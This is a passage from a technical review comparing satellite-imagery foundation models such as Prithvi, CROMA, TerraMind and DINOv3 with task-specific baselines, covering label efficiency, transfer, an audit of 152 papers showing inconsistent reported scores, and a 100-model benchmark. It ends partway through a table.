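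These tests did not include a U-Net, so they cannot show that a pretrained model needs fewer labels than a task-specific one. They also do not separate the effect of Clay's pretraining from the effect of the number of weights trained. Clay had 26 million weights to train, compared with 410 million for DOFA and 650 million for Prithvi, so it had less capacity to overfit on five images. The study concludes that foundation models improve flood maps with less computation, but it timed them only against one another.

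### Where the advantage changes sign

The advantage of pretraining, A(*n*), can be negative with many labels and positive with few. Khallaghi, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Robustness of Prithvi Geospatial Foundation Model for Coastal Habitat Mapping*, found this pattern when mapping mangrove forests and the fish and shrimp ponds that often replace them. They fine-tuned Prithvi and trained a U-Net from scratch on 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 5 per cent of a new labelled dataset, and also tested both under domain shift. The U-Net did better in every experiment except those with 12.5 and 5 per cent of the data, so for this task A(*n*) changed sign somewhere between 25 and 12.5 per cent of the training set.

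Castiglioni and colleagues compared models for crop mapping using all the labels, then 50, 10 and 1 per cent of them. With all the labels, the small U-TAE network did better than a frozen CROMA. Their dataset has about 2,400 series of Sentinel-2 images from France, so 1 per cent is at most 24 series. The table gives mIoU with 35 dates per series.

| Share of labels | U-TAE, from scratch | CROMA, frozen | CROMA, fully fine-tuned | Fine-tuned CROMA minus U-TAE |
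|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 59.0 | 56.7 | 61.1 | +2.1 |
| 50% | 55.2 | 52.2 | 57.1 | +1.9 |
| 10% | 39.4 | 37.4 | 45.3 | +5.9 |
| 1% | 21.4 | 25.5 | 26.4 | +5.0 |

When the models received more than one date, the frozen CROMA encoder beat U-TAE only with 1 per cent of the labels. With 10 per cent, it did so only when they received a single date, although Castiglioni and colleagues write that it outperforms U-TAE when labels are scarce. Fine-tuning the encoder helped at every label fraction, and most at 10 per cent, where it added 8 points. The low-label tests in PANGAEA and Cryo-Bench, which kept encoders frozen, may therefore understate what pretrained models can do.

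The scores also allow a rough estimate of how many labels pretraining saves. U-TAE scored 39.4 with 10 per cent of the labels and 55.2 with 50 per cent. If its score rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of labels, it would need about 18 per cent of them to match the 45.3 that CROMA reached with 10 per cent. By this estimate, pretraining saved a little under half of the labels, but the user has to train 350 million weights with CROMA, compared with 1.1 million with U-TAE.

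Additional dates helped more than pretraining. With all the labels but only one image per site, the best pretrained model scored 19.5. U-TAE scored twice that with a tenth of the labels and images from 35 dates. Since one label covers a field for the whole season, the extra images need no further labels.

The percentage of labels used means little unless you also know the size of the dataset and how rare the target is. Pant fine-tuned Prithvi to find farm fields in Cambodia on 11 image tiles instead of 107, and its AUROC stayed at 0.94 or higher. In Kenya, the same model trained on 155 tiles reached only 0.77. Fields cover about 23 per cent of the pixels in the Cambodian data and 0.1 per cent in the Kenyan data, so the Kenyan model had far fewer examples of fields. Pant reduced the training set only for Prithvi, so the Cambodian result does not show that a U-Net would have needed more tiles.

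### New floods: pretraining or the transformer design?

Dasgupta and Zouaidi (2026), in *Do Geospatial Foundation Models Improve SAR-Based Flood Mapping?*, compared Prithvi, a U-Net and SegFormer, a transformer designed to label every pixel. They trained the models on Kuro Siwo, which has 67,490 Sentinel-1 radar tiles from 43 floods. They then tested them on held-out Kuro Siwo tiles and, to measure transfer, on the hand-labelled part of Sen1Floods11, which other people had annotated.

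| Model | Familiar data (mIoU) | Unseen dataset (mIoU) |
|---|---|---|
| Prithvi | about 82 | 76.8 |
| SegFormer | about 82 | 77.2 |
| U-Net | about 82 | 71.2 |

On familiar data the choice of model made almost no difference. On the unseen dataset Prithvi beat the U-Net by 5.6 points, but SegFormer, which has no satellite pretraining, did just as well as Prithvi. The gain is therefore not strong evidence that satellite pretraining helps under distribution shift. Prithvi and SegFormer are both transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image, and Dasgupta and Zouaidi found that the convolutional networks tended to miss large continuous floods. The transformers marked too much area as water along complicated shorelines, but this hurt their overall results less.

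They also found that pretraining Prithvi on optical images raised its mIoU by 3.4 per cent. If that gain applies to the unseen dataset, Prithvi without pretraining would have scored about 73 to 74, depending on whether the figure is a relative gain or a difference in points. That is still 2 or 3 points above the U-Net, so design and pretraining would each explain roughly half of Prithvi's lead. The split is also uncertain because SegFormer may have benefited from pretraining too. Its encoder is widely available with weights pretrained on ImageNet photographs, and the researchers may have started from those.

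Kaushik and colleagues' radar results also suggest that the transformer design explains part of Prithvi's lead over the U-Net, since TransNorm, trained from scratch, beat the U-Net by 7 points. But Prithvi beat the U-Net by 22 points, so the design explains a much smaller part of the lead in this case.

Most radar tiles show no flood. In Dasgupta and Zouaidi's study, limiting the number of these tiles in each training pass raised mIoU by about 7 per cent, a larger gain than pretraining gave. Versions of the foundation model with up to 94 per cent fewer weights were about as accurate as the full one.

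### Farm fields in another country

Pant's 30 transfers between countries are the best-controlled test of geographic transfer, and the U-Net did best overall. The table compares each model's average AUROC in the country where it was trained with its average in the other countries.

| Model | Same country | New country | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, from scratch | 0.950 | 0.826 | 0.124 |
| TerraMind, frozen | 0.902 | 0.781 | 0.121 |
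| TerraMind, fine-tuned | 0.915 | 0.781 | 0.134 |
| Prithvi, frozen | 0.915 | 0.767 | 0.148 |
| Prithvi, fine-tuned | 0.933 | 0.780 | 0.153 |

None of the pretrained models' scores dropped noticeably less than the U-Net's in new regions, and Prithvi's dropped more, so these results give no sign that pretraining makes models more robust to new places. Leaving out Kenya, where the pretrained models failed even when trained there, raises their averages but does not change the conclusion. The U-Net and the frozen TerraMind then both score about 0.96 in the region they were trained on and lose 0.12 in new ones.

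Which model does better depends on the measure. On intersection over union, frozen TerraMind beat the U-Net by 0.02 across all 30 transfers and by 0.05 without Kenya. AUROC depends only on how a model orders the pixels, while intersection over union depends on which pixels it gives a probability above 0.5. The U-Net probably still orders pixels well in a new country but gives them probabilities that are too high or too low. A user with a few local labels could correct that by moving the threshold, but a user with none would get a better map from TerraMind.

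Pant also measured how much the choice of labels can affect a comparison. Outlines of individual fields are scarce, so researchers often use the "cropland" class of a global land-cover map instead. On the same pixels, a random forest, which classifies each pixel using only that pixel's bands, had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.96 against the cropland class and between 0.55 and 0.82 against real field outlines. Cropland can be recognised by its colour, but finding a field's extent requires some knowledge of the surroundings. A study that used the easier labels could therefore find a simple baseline as good as a foundation model. One that used real outlines but compared the foundation model only with a random forest would find a large advantage, most of which disappears when the baseline is a U-Net.

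### Crop maps in new regions

In *Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models for Agriculture Applications*, Shang, Das and Eldawy (2026) fine-tuned Prithvi, SpectralGPT and SatMAE to map crops in Iowa, North Carolina, California and Minnesota. In each state they trained on one area of 800 to 1,300 square kilometres, chose settings on a second and tested on a third. They report that all three models perform much worse in new regions. Averaged over the crop classes, SpectralGPT's mIoU ranged from 26.0 in North Carolina to 7.5 in California, and Prithvi's from 12.0 in Iowa to 0.02 in California. Scores for winter wheat and sorghum were close to zero almost everywhere.

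The researchers did not test the models on held-out tiles from the training area, so the experiment does not measure degradation. The low scores could come from the move to a new area, the difficulty of identifying the crops or faults in training. Faults are a serious possibility for Prithvi, whose intersection over union for corn in Iowa was 33.7. A map that labelled every pixel as corn would score the percentage of the test area under corn, which may well be higher than 33.7 in that part of Iowa. SatMAE scored 45.7 in Iowa and 3.2 in Minnesota, a gap so large that Shang and colleagues are checking their own evaluation for errors.

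The study also includes no network trained from scratch, so even a proven drop would not show whether pretraining makes it smaller. Each model ran once, each had a different optimiser, and Prithvi had a different type of decoder from the other two. SpectralGPT was used without its pretrained first layer, which did not fit the stack of three dates.

Kolluru, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability and operational reliability of a Prithvi crop classification foundation model*, tested a downloadable model on 37 new sites in 12 countries without further training. The model is a 600-million-weight Prithvi that its developers had fine-tuned on about 5,000 images of the United States. They compared its maps with the official or research crop map for each region. The share of correct pixels averaged 65 per cent in the United States, 55 in South America, 46 in Canada and 40 in Europe.

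Accuracy seems to fall with distance from the training data, but the trend depends on the measure. When every class counts equally, the F1 score is 34 in the United States, 25 in Europe, 19 in South America and 16 in Canada. The reference maps also differ between continents in their categories and errors, which may explain some of the decline.

In another experiment, Kolluru and colleagues changed only the dates of the three input images, comparing images from the local growing season with images from outside it at eight sites. Accuracy fell at all eight, from 84 to 36 per cent at Kearney in Nebraska and from 76 to 10 per cent at Urbana in Illinois. Crops can be told apart mainly by how they grow over the season, so mistimed images lack the signal that the model depends on. Accuracy fell much less for forest, water and built-up land. Bad timing can therefore reduce accuracy as much as a move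 to another continent, although the experiment does not measure how much of Europe's low score came from timing.

The model's confidence was a poor guide to its errors. At Urbana its average confidence fell only from 78 to 57 per cent, even though nine-tenths of its predictions were wrong. Across the eight sites, the model misclassified between 12 and 51 per cent of each mistimed scene with a confidence of at least 50 per cent. Running the model 20 times with random parts of its output stage switched off was a better check, because the uncertainty measured this way rose at every mistimed site. Merging the classes the model most often confused, which reduced the number from 13 to 10, raised accuracy by 8.4 points on average without retraining.

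Kolluru and colleagues also found that this version of Prithvi did better than its smaller predecessor under the same procedure, but they did not compare it with a task-specific model. They cite earlier work in which conventional models typically needed about 3,000 labelled samples per class to recover their accuracy in a new region. Testing whether Prithvi could recover with fewer would help test the claim that foundation models reduce the need for labels.

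### Moving to another sensor

SatVision-TOA is a 3-billion-weight NASA model for clouds and other large-scale features. Spradlin, Caraballo-Vega and colleagues (2024) pretrained it to fill in masked parts of 100 million images from MODIS, an instrument that passes over each place about once a day. They included cloudy images, which most satellite archives leave out. After fine-tuning to predict the vertical structure of clouds, the model scored an mIoU of 46.4, against 21.9 for a plain convolutional network without pretraining. A specialist would probably have used a better baseline.

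In *Deep Learning Approaches for Cloud Property Retrieval*, Murphy, Zhang and colleagues compared SatVision-TOA with stronger baselines on about 15,000 image tiles from ABI, an instrument on a weather satellite that stays above one point on the equator. The four tasks were detecting clouds, identifying their phase (such as liquid or ice), and estimating their optical depth (how much light they block) and particle size. The researchers trained a separate model for each task and then one model for all four.

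| Task | SatVision-TOA, one task | U-Net, one task | SatVision-TOA, all tasks | U-Nets, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud mask (mIoU) | 83.8 | 89.6 | 89.5 | 90.9 |
| Cloud phase (mIoU) | 71.3 | 66.4 | 70.1 | 70.0 |
| Optical depth (R²) | 0.754 | 0.717 | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| Particle size (R²) | 0.680 | 0.738 | 0.793 | 0.786 |
| Training time | 1 h 41 min to 1 h 57 min each | 17 to 20 min each | 2 h 30 min | 46 min |

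R² is the share of the variation a model explains, so 1 is perfect. The foundation model did better than the U-Nets on two of the four tasks when each model was trained on one task, and narrowly better on two when each was trained on all four, but it took three to six times as long to train. Murphy and colleagues describe the U-Nets as trained from scratch, but the U-Nets' encoders had been pretrained on ordinary photographs. The study therefore compares two kinds of pretraining, and pretraining on 100 million satellite images gave no clear advantage over pretraining on photographs.

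The change of sensor was also fairly mild, since 14 of ABI's 16 bands closely match MODIS bands. The model did best when it received only those 14. Adding a small network to compress all 16 bands into the 14 inputs lowered the all-task model's cloud-phase score from 70.1 to 53.4, so the extra information did not make up for inputs that looked less like the pretraining data.

Methods that ignore neighbouring pixels did surprisingly well. A decision tree trained on only 200 images scored 90.3 on the cloud mask and 72.9 on phase, and a related method, gradient boosting, reached an R² of 0.786 on optical depth. Murphy and colleagues warn that results from such a small sample may not generalise. These methods may have done well because the labels come from the US weather agency's own algorithm, which computes cloud properties from the same instrument's measurements. If each pixel contains most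 of the information needed, a large model of spatial patterns has little to add.

### Segment Anything on buildings and rivers

Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM) was trained on ordinary photographs to outline an object that a user marks with a point or a box. *Investigating the Generalizability of Segment Anything Model for Large-Scale Geospatial Segmentation* (Mansour, Walther and colleagues, 2026) applied it without fine-tuning to buildings in aerial photographs with 40-centimetre pixels, and to lakes and rivers in Sentinel-2 images. Both datasets come from Upper Bavaria, so the study tests transfer to new objects and sensors but provides little evidence about transfer to new regions, although it is presented as a test of both.

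When given a box around each true object, SAM reached an F1 of 84 on buildings but 43 on water. Rivers are long and thin, and SAM often outlined the land around them too. Discarding every outline more than five times the size of the true one raised the water score to 78, but a user without the true map could not do this.

In practice, another method has to find the objects first. The best automatic combination for buildings scored 67, using SAM to outline everything in the image and RemoteCLIP, which was trained on captioned satellite and aerial images, to pick out the buildings. For water, the same approach scored 61 with a smaller version of RemoteCLIP and 43 with the larger version that had done best on buildings. The water dataset's developers had reported an F1 above 80 with a network designed for the task and trained on more bands than red, green and blue.

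Pretraining on satellite images did not help consistently. RemoteSAM, a similar model trained on satellite and aerial images, scored 54 on buildings, compared with 60 for SAM guided by a general object detector. On water, RemoteSAM scored higher than the guided SAM, 27 against 10, but still did poorly. A few labels helped on buildings but not on water. Mansour and colleagues gave CLIP, the general model behind RemoteCLIP, a small adapter built from eight labelled examples. Its score on buildings rose from 49 to 62, close to RemoteCLIP's, but its score on water fell from 33 to 24.

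## An audit of 152 published papers

Benchmarks such as PANGAEA score every model with one procedure. A paper that introduces a new foundation model may instead copy some of its comparison scores from earlier papers. The comparison is valid only if a model gets about the same score on a given test whoever runs it. *No One Knows the State of the Art in Geospatial Foundation Models*, by Corley and colleagues (posted in May 2026, revised in November), checks whether this holds across 152 papers on satellite models.

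### Choosing and reading the papers

Corley and colleagues started from the papers in two existing surveys. They added newer work by following citations in two scholarly databases, and older work by searching for papers from 2019 to 2023 that predate the term "foundation model". Only 46 per cent of the 152 papers describe their own model as a foundation model. The others cover earlier networks pretrained without human labels. Corley and colleagues left out papers from 2026, paywalled papers they could not process in bulk, and several hundred further candidates, most of which had no publicly released weights, code or pretraining data. They think including these would have made the findings look worse.

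Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5 Codex, extracted each paper's model, pretraining data and test scores, and whether the weights and code were public. A second pass by language models flagged conflicting entries, and people then checked the extracted fields against the papers. An annotator study of 37 papers found 89.3 per cent agreement. Individual entries may therefore still contain errors, and one misread score can create a false disagreement between two papers.

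### Same model, same test, different score

Corley and colleagues grouped the scores by model, dataset, measure and type of test, such as a linear probe or full fine-tuning. Of these groups, 252 had scores from at least two papers. The highest and lowest scores within a group differed by 5 points or more in 47 groups, and by 10 or more in 18. The median gap was 0.1 point.

The small median gap doesn't necessarily mean that the results are reproducible, because a score copied from another paper gives a gap of zero without a new run. Corley and colleagues put the normal variation between training runs at about one point, ten times the median gap, so many of the matching scores are probably copies. Others may come from separate runs that agree, since a nearest-neighbour test on frozen features gives the same result every time if the images are prepared in the same way.

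CROMA's score on a dataset of cashew plantations is 31.8 in one paper and 62.2 in another, on nominally the same test with a frozen encoder. In PANGAEA, by comparison, CROMA and the U-Net were less than 3 points apart on average with all the labels. Corley and colleagues suspect that the difference between the two papers comes from details they do not describe, such as the decoder on top of the encoder. That is plausible, because Marti Escofet and colleagues found that scores on cashew plantations depend heavily on how the model is adapted.

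An earlier version of the audit had 301 groups and 46 gaps of more than 10 points. The drop to 18 suggests that the count depends heavily on how strictly the researchers match one experiment with another. Seven of the ten largest gaps listed in the earlier version involve three sets of papers. For example, five papers fine-tuned SeCo, an early satellite model, on a set of aerial photographs. Four reported between 89.6 and 92.9 per cent, and the fifth, which introduced the CtxMIM model, reported 61.5. The CtxMIM paper's score for another rival model was also far below the scores other papers reported for it.

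So the gaps are correlated, because when one team uses an unusual procedure, the scores of all the models it reruns shift together. Comparisons within that team's paper can still be fair if its own model went through the same procedure. If the team tuned only its own model, that model would appear better by a margin that came mostly from the tuning.

The same could happen to a U-Net, but the audit does not measure how often. Before counting, Corley and colleagues removed networks trained from scratch, networks pretrained on ImageNet and simpler methods such as decision trees, so their figures describe only how consistently papers report foundation models. They also did not run the same count on another field, so it is unclear whether satellite papers disagree more than papers on ordinary photographs.

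### Many benchmarks, missing weights

Ranking models across papers also requires shared tests. The 152 papers used 401 different benchmarks, an average of 2.6 evaluations per benchmark. The three most popular (EuroSAT, RESISC45 and AID, all tests of whole-image classification) account for only 10.6 per cent of the evaluations. Of 143 papers, 50 used none of the ten most common benchmarks. The number of benchmarks that appear in only one paper rose from 13 in 2022 to 98 in 2025, although a growing number of papers would explain part of the rise. Some variety is reasonable, since colour photographs are not a useful test of a model for radar images.

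Corley and colleagues report that 59 of the 152 papers (39 per cent) released no model weights. In 26 of these, the researchers stated that they had not released weights. For the other 33, Corley and colleagues found no weights but could not be certain, so the true share is between 17 and 39 per cent. They also found 29 papers with public code but no trained model. They present these as additional to the 59, but they also count 93 papers with public weights. Since 93 and 59 add up to all 152 papers, the 29 must be among the 59.

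Missing weights most directly undermine the claim that pretrained models can be reused with little compute, since a user who has only the code must repeat the compute-intensive pretraining. They also make disputes over scores hard to settle, because nobody else can rerun the model.

### Resizing and normalising images

Differences in image preparation alone can produce gaps as large as those in the audit. In an earlier study, *Revisiting pre-trained remote sensing model benchmarks*, Corley, Dodhia and colleagues (2023) measured this effect on a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet photographs, using a five-nearest-neighbour classifier.

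The network was pretrained on photographs 224 pixels wide, but many satellite datasets consist of much smaller tiles. EuroSAT has 27,000 Sentinel-2 tiles of 64 by 64 pixels in ten land-cover classes. So2Sat has tiles of 32 by 32 pixels in 17 classes of urban and natural surroundings. Enlarging the tiles to 224 pixels raised accuracy by 11 percentage points on EuroSAT and by 32 on So2Sat.

A ResNet-50 shrinks each side of an image by a factor of 32 before its last layer, so a 64-pixel tile becomes a 2 by 2 grid of features. Enlarging the tile to 224 pixels adds no information, but it suits the network because it produces the same 7 by 7 grid as in pretraining.

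Normalisation, which rescales the pixel values, also affects accuracy. Researchers usually divide Sentinel-2's stored values by 10,000 to get reflectance, the share of light that the ground reflects. But networks pretrained on ImageNet are trained on bands with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On EuroSAT's colour bands at 224 pixels, accuracy was 66 per cent with reflectance values and 91 per cent with standardised ones.

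The table gives results with all the spectral bands. The satellite network is also a ResNet-50, pretrained on Sentinel-2 images with a contrastive method. The last column gives results using only the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each band, without a network.

| Dataset | ImageNet network, original size | ImageNet network, 224 pixels | Satellite network, 224 pixels | Random weights, 224 pixels | Four statistics per band |
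|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 78.7 | 89.8 | 93.7 | 87.2 | 89.6 |
| So2Sat, random split | 56.2 | 88.5 | 96.2 | 84.1 | 91.1 |
| So2Sat, geographic split | 42.1 | 50.3 | 53.5 | 45.7 | 47.9 |
| BigEarthNet (land cover) | 63.0 | 65.9 | 70.2 | 66.3 | 71.3 |
| TreeSatAI (tree species) | 30.7 | 41.3 | 44.1 | 48.5 | 51.6 |

The first three rows show accuracy, and the last two show mean average precision, a score for images that can have several labels. The 32-point gain is for a random split of So2Sat, where test tiles can come from the same areas as training tiles. On the split that tests new areas, enlarging the tiles added 8 points.

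Testing on images at their original small size can make satellite pretraining look better than it is. On EuroSAT's colour bands, the satellite network led the ImageNet network by 12 points at the original size and by less than 5 at 224 pixels. On So2Sat's random split, also in colour, enlarging the images cut its lead from 9 points to 1. Changing the classifier as well as the image size can even reverse a ranking. When Corley and colleagues compared SeCo with an ImageNet network of the same design on EuroSAT, SeCo led by 93.1 to 86.4 with a linear probe on the original tiles but trailed by 85.6 to 90.6 with nearest neighbours on enlarged tiles.

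With enlarged tiles, the satellite network still beat the ImageNet network on all five tests in the table, so pretraining on satellite images helped. But it scored below the simple statistics on BigEarthNet and TreeSatAI, partly because the nearest-neighbour test cannot learn which of a network's 2,048 features matter for the task. Other groups' satellite models scored above 80 on BigEarthNet after fine-tuning, compared with 71.3 for the statistics.

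### When the model and the data change together

Even if every paper prepared its images identically, readers often could not tell why one foundation model beats another, because a new model usually comes with a new pretraining archive. Corley and colleagues could identify the pretraining data in 126 papers, and 94 of these used a combination of datasets that no other paper used. The most popular dataset, a collection of aerial images called MillionAID, appears in only nine papers.

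Write S(*m*, *d*) for the score of a model with design *m* pretrained on data *d*. Suppose a paper introduces a new design *m*₁ and a new archive *d*₁, and compares the result with an older design *m*₀ pretrained on *d*₀. The gain is

S(*m*₁, *d*₁) − S(*m*₀, *d*₀) = [S(*m*₁, *d*₀) − S(*m*₀, *d*₀)] + [S(*m*₁, *d*₁) − S(*m*₁, *d*₀)]

The left bracket is the effect of the design and the right bracket is the effect of the data. Both contain S(*m*₁, *d*₀), the score of the new design on the old data, which the paper does not report.

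Suppose an old model scores 60 and a new model, with a different design and better data, scores 66. These two scores don't show where the gain comes from, because the score of the new design on the old data is missing. If that score is 66, the whole gain comes from the design. If it is 60, the whole gain comes from the data. If it is 57, the new design is worse than the old one, and the better data more than make up for the difference.

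Pretraining the new design on the old data would supply the missing comparison, but the share of the improvement credited to each change could still depend on the order of the changes. For example, a large network might beat a small one only when it has a large archive to learn from. Researchers would then also need to pretrain the old design on the new data to see how the two changes interact.

In *Why you shouldn’t trust results tables in remote-sensing-foundation-model (RSFM) papers*, a 2026 conference talk, Fuller points out that besides design and data, models vary in length of training and in their inputs and outputs. He notes that models can differ in all these ways and still share the label "ViT-B", the name of a standard size of vision transformer. As a result, he argues, researchers have learned very little about which pretraining methods work best on satellite images.

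*Pretrain Where?* (2026) provides the best evidence that data alone can change a ranking. Hannah Kerner worked on both this study and the audit. The researchers built one global pretraining dataset and one for each continent, then tested the resulting models around the world. Pretraining on European images gave the best results globally and on other continents, beating even models pretrained on images of the continent being tested. Across ten pretraining datasets, performance correlated strongly only with the variety of spectral values, and weakly with the variety of continents, biomes and land cover. Developers who credit a gain to a new design or to an archive with wider geographic coverage may therefore be mistaken about its cause.

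Corley and colleagues also cite the 2023 study on resizing as proof that this kind of confusion can hide real effects, but it fits the argument poorly because it varied how images were prepared and did not test the effect of pretraining data. They single out BigEarthNet as a case where gains over ImageNet pretraining shrink or vanish, but enlarging the images there raised the ImageNet network's score by only 2 to 3 points, and the satellite network stayed 4 to 6 points ahead.

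The problem matters more for explaining why a model does better than for choosing one. Someone choosing a model for a flood map only needs to know which one makes the better map, but developers deciding how to build the next model need to know which change produced the gain.

### Six standards, and the objections

Corley and colleagues propose six standards:

1. Release the model's weights under a named licence, or give the reason for withholding them.
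2. Report scores on a shared core of test datasets.
3. Mark every baseline score as copied or rerun.
4. Report how much the main results vary between runs.
5. Build one shared testing tool that every developer runs, with fixed task definitions and automatic checks.
6. Include a controlled comparison whenever the pretraining data, the design and the training method do not change one at a time.

Lehmann and colleagues, five of whom worked on the audit, have since built the kind of tool the fifth standard describes. A shared tool makes scores repeatable, but Corley and colleagues acknowledge that a repeatable test can still be the wrong one. For instance, if the test tiles lie next to the training tiles, every run will overstate accuracy in the same way.

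None of the six standards requires a comparison with a task-specific model, so a paper could meet all of them without showing whether its foundation model beats a well-tuned U-Net. The 2023 study recommended including simple baselines in every comparison, but listed only an ImageNet network, random convolutional features and image statistics.

In the audit, Corley and colleagues criticize how researchers report and compare models, but write that they "are not claiming that pretrained satellite-imagery backbones are useless" (a backbone is the pretrained network that others build on). Several of them develop such models. Fuller led the work on CROMA, and Hamed Alemohammad helped develop the first Prithvi model, which Jakubik, Roy and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Foundation Models for Generalist Geospatial Artificial Intelligence*. Corley and colleagues call the problems a failure of coordination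 and say that they contributed to them.

Corley and colleagues also answer four objections, including that the field is young and will correct itself. They reply that papers have not converged on common benchmarks since 2023. To the objection that satellite data vary too much for a single standard, they agree that different sensors need different tests, but point out that this cannot explain why two papers disagree about the same model on the same dataset. Another objection is that a few careless papers cause most of the trouble. Corley and colleagues reply that readers have no public way of telling which papers are careful. Many of the largest gaps trace back to the same few papers, so this objection has some force, but it does not help a user who has to choose a model from the published scores.

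The remaining objection is that some developers cannot release their weights or data. Corley and colleagues agree that closed models such as AlphaEarth can still be valuable, and ask only that developers say when they face this constraint.

At least some developers accept the diagnosis. Paolo Fraccaro, who worked on the first Prithvi model at IBM, also helped create *GEO-Bench-2*, a shared benchmark from IBM and ServiceNow. Fraccaro, Lacoste and colleagues write that limits in the scope, licensing, reproducibility and usability of existing evaluations make models harder to compare. Corley and colleagues agree that a public leaderboard is the right approach, but doubt that it will work unless developers also adopt common rules for producing the scores.

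## One hundred pretrained models under one test procedure

The audit's fifth standard called for one testing tool that every developer runs. In November 2026 Lehmann and colleagues tested 100 models with such a tool, geo-eval-harness. Of these models, 45 were pretrained on satellite or aerial images, 53 were pretrained on ordinary photographs, and two had no pretraining and served as controls. Because every model went through the same code, the results are good evidence on whether the pretraining images need to come from satellites. They are weaker evidence on whether pretraining beats training from scratch, because the rankings include no U-Net trained that way.

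A network pretrained on photographs is a strong baseline. Anyone can download one for free, and the best were trained on far more images than most satellite models. Meta trained DINOv3, a family of general vision models, on 1.7 billion web images, while TerraMind's archive holds nine million samples. Meta also released DINOv3-SAT, which has the same design as the large DINOv3 transformer (303 million weights) but was trained on 493 million colour satellite images with pixels 0.6 metres wide.

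### How the tool treats each model

Small mistakes in preparing images can ruin a model's score without producing an error message. Some datasets store the blue band before the red one, and a network built for red first will still run but treat blue as red. geo-eval-harness therefore describes every band in every dataset, including its wavelength and average value. For each model, the tool picks the bands the model accepts, puts them in the right order and rescales them. Developers of several models, including Prithvi, TerraMind, CROMA and OlmoEarth, reviewed the results and found mistakes in how the tool prepared some models' inputs.

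For the six classification datasets, Lehmann and colleagues froze each encoder and tested its features with a five-nearest-neighbour classifier and a linear probe. For the 14 mapping datasets, they trained a UPerNet decoder on top of the encoder, which they either froze or adapted with LoRA at rank 8. They ran each mapping experiment three times. Thirty-four models have LoRA results on all 14 mapping datasets. A model's overall position is its average rank across the datasets, so 1.0 would mean first place on every one.

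### Which pretraining images gave the best maps

The large DINOv3 transformer had the best average rank, 6.0, followed by DINOv3-SAT at 6.9 and SwinV2-L, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet photographs, at 7.6. Only two of the ten best models were built specifically for Earth observation, DEO Swin (ninth) and OlmoEarth v1.2 base (tenth). DINOv3-SAT could count as a third because it was pretrained on satellite images, but Lehmann and colleagues group it with the other DINOv3 models.

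A model's average rank depends on which datasets are included. Four of the 14 datasets are multispectral, four contain aerial or very-high-resolution optical images, five contain radar images, and one maps buildings in PlanetScope images. The table gives the mean mIoU for each of the three larger groups, calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Pretraining images | Average rank | Multispectral | Aerial and very high resolution | Radar |
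|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, large transformer | Web photographs | 6.0 | 74.8 | 66.2 | 56.1 |
| DINOv3-SAT | Colour satellite | 6.9 | 74.1 | 65.3 | 56.5 |
| SwinV2-L | ImageNet photographs | 7.6 | 74.7 | 64.5 | 55.2 |
| DEO Swin | Satellite | 12.9 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 54.0 |
| OlmoEarth v1.2 base | Satellite | 14.3 | 79.5 | 59.5 | 51.3 |
| TerraMind large | Satellite | 15.3 | 77.5 | 60.4 | 53.5 |

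OlmoEarth leads DINOv3 by almost 5 points on multispectral images but trails it by almost 7 on aerial images. Choosing between them by average rank alone would therefore mean using the weaker model for one of the two image types.

On each of the four aerial and very-high-resolution datasets, the best satellite-specific model scored 1.5 to 4.0 points below the best ImageNet or DINOv3 model. The gap was smallest for building outlines in four cities and largest for land cover in the LoveDA dataset. One likely reason is that most satellite models learned mainly from images with pixels 10 to 30 metres wide, where a house fills about one pixel. Photographs contain edges, corners and textures at many sizes, which are closer to the features a network uses to outline a roof.

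The radar results are harder to explain, because a radar image looks nothing like a photograph. DINOv3 scored 70.3 on glacier fronts, while the best satellite-specific model, DEO Swin, scored 62.5. On flood mapping with Sentinel-1, SwinV2-L (81.2) and OlmoEarth (81.1) scored about the same. TerraMind was pretrained partly on Sentinel-1 images but did not lead on any of the five radar datasets. Three of the five come partly or entirely from other radar satellites, so its Sentinel-1 pretraining may not have carried over to them. LoRA also lets an encoder pretrained on photographs adapt to radar images, although DINOv3 did well with a frozen encoder too, with an average rank of 7.4 across all the datasets.

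### Extra bands or satellite pretraining?

Most of OlmoEarth's multispectral lead comes from one dataset, floods in Sentinel-2 images, where it scored 88.8 and DINOv3 scored 76.3. Its lead on the other three datasets was 3.1 points for field boundaries, 2.7 for burn scars and 0.5 for clouds.

OlmoEarth also received the infrared bands, while DINOv3 received only red, green and blue, so the 12.5-point gap on floods could come from the extra bands, from satellite pretraining or from both. PANGAEA suggests that the bands matter most, since its U-Net trained from scratch on all bands easily beat its pretrained networks that used only colour on the same flood dataset. Including a U-Net in geo-eval-harness would have helped separate the two explanations.

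The classification results are a little more informative, because Lehmann and colleagues tested models with and without the extra bands. They averaged scores across four datasets, covering land cover in Europe, urban surroundings, EuroSAT, and the causes of forest loss. The best model with all bands was OlmoEarth v1.3 base, at 78.4. With colour alone, the best was DINOv3-SAT, at 75.8, and the large DINOv3 transformer pretrained on web photographs scored 75.0. Satellite pretraining and extra bands together therefore added about 3 points over pretraining on web photographs.

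Using all the bands lowered the scores of 49 of the 53 photograph-pretrained models, by a median of 2.0 points. DINOv3 fell from 75.0 to 69.7. For each added band, the tool copies the weights that the model learned for red, green and blue. A frozen encoder cannot adapt to the new bands, so it treats infrared light as another colour. Even DOFA, which can accept any band, lost 1.8 points. OlmoEarth's variants gained between 5.1 and 12.9 points because they had learned to use those bands in pretraining.

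The 300-million-weight Prithvi, a multispectral model, scored 73.5 with all its bands, below DINOv3 with three bands. On tree species in Germany, one of the untrained controls did about as well as the best satellite models. This control, which fits a linear probe to features from random convolutional filters, scored 64.2 with all bands, compared with 64.6 for TerraMind and 64.1 for DOFA.

### Pairs of networks that differ mainly in their images

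DINOv3 and DINOv3-SAT share a design and a training method, so comparing them is close to a controlled test of pretraining data. Agrawal, Sathish and Nambiar (2026), in *Satellite Pretraining Is Not One Thing*, compared five such pairs on five datasets in which each colour image shows one kind of scene, such as an airport or a forest. They kept the encoders frozen, trained on 10 per cent of the images and repeated this with six random splits. The table gives the satellite model's lead over its photograph-pretrained counterpart under a linear probe, in percentage points.

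| Satellite model | Photograph-pretrained counterpart | EuroSAT | RESISC45 | UC Merced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SatDINO | DINO | +0.1 | +1.7 | +0.8 |
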